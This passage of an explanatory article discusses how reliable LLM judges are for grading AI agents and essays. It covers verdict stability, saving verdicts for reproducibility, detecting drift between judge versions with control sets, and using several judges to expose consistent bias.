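The samples are also too small to rank the agents. Eight of Claude Opus 5's 20 passes on Agents' Last Exam cleared all four checks, compared with one of Gemini 3.6 Flash's 13, but the intervals overlap. GPT-5.5 did all the voting, including on agents from OpenAI, its developer. The four researchers all work at Centific, an AI data company. They plan to release the code only once a journal or conference accepts the paper, so outsiders can't yet repeat the work.

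The number of checks a pass should have to clear depends on what the pass is used for. A prize jury would want the first two, to confirm that the entrant earned the pass under the published rule. A regulator would also want the stability check. The 19 passes should not replace the 84 in an estimate of general ability, because the layer checks passes for grounds to reject them and rarely turns a failure into a pass.

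### Rules, judges and records

The Trust Layer starts with a deterministic grader and uses a model for what that grader can't check. The hybrid graders for GAIA and mathematics similarly apply fixed rules first and send only the rejected answers to a judge. This limits the share of verdicts that can flip. If the rules pass 60 percent of answers and the judge flips on 5 percent of the rest, only 2 percent of all verdicts are unstable. However, the judge gets the less obvious answers, so its flip rate may be higher than on an ordinary sample.

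Saving every verdict makes a published average reproducible even if the judge might give different verdicts on a second run. Anyone can recompute the average from the saved verdicts, and in a dispute both sides can read what the judge wrote. The record should include the output, the judge's instructions and full reply, and the model version that the server reported. A competition can declare the saved verdict final and allow an appeal to a person, which prevents an entrant from asking for regrades until one passes.

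Saved verdicts do not keep grading consistent if a different judge grades later outputs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested how well a fixed control set can detect such a change. Twelve model judges marked 2,377 student essays, and the study compared older and newer versions of several judges. All five version changes made the marking harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

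Marking the same 20 control essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes. Detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays, because a small shift is harder to tell from ordinary variation in the marks. The control set should therefore be large enough to detect the smallest change that would matter to the user.

If the control essays also have human marks, they can be used to correct the scores. This correction reduced the 133-point shift to almost nothing. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed at a pass mark fell from 56 to 10 percent. The correction moves the whole scale, so it can't fix a judge's error on a particular essay. Sunkavalli used one cloud platform, so each comparison of versions may reflect changes in the platform's software as well as in the model.

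A benchmark's owners can also fix the judge's version in advance, but some model names refer to whatever version is current, and a provider restricted access to one of Sunkavalli's judges during the study. The owners can prepare for losing access to a judge by having a replacement grade the control set while the old one is still available.

Ayyagari wants leaderboards to have each output graded at least five times and to publish a confidence interval for the flip rate. They should also report how many outputs each judge grades inconsistently, how much those grades vary, and which neighboring ranks the data can't separate. A benchmark that needs one official verdict per output must decide in advance how to combine the gradings, and using an odd number of pass-or-fail gradings avoids ties.

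Ayyagari also recommends using more than one judge, because regrading can't reveal a preference that a judge has every time. Gemini consistently picked the expected winner in 12 of Ayyagari's 15 pairs of models, but only 8 pairs came out as expected with every judge that graded them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18 to 29 percent of model pairs, although a length limit that cut off some answers affects these figures.
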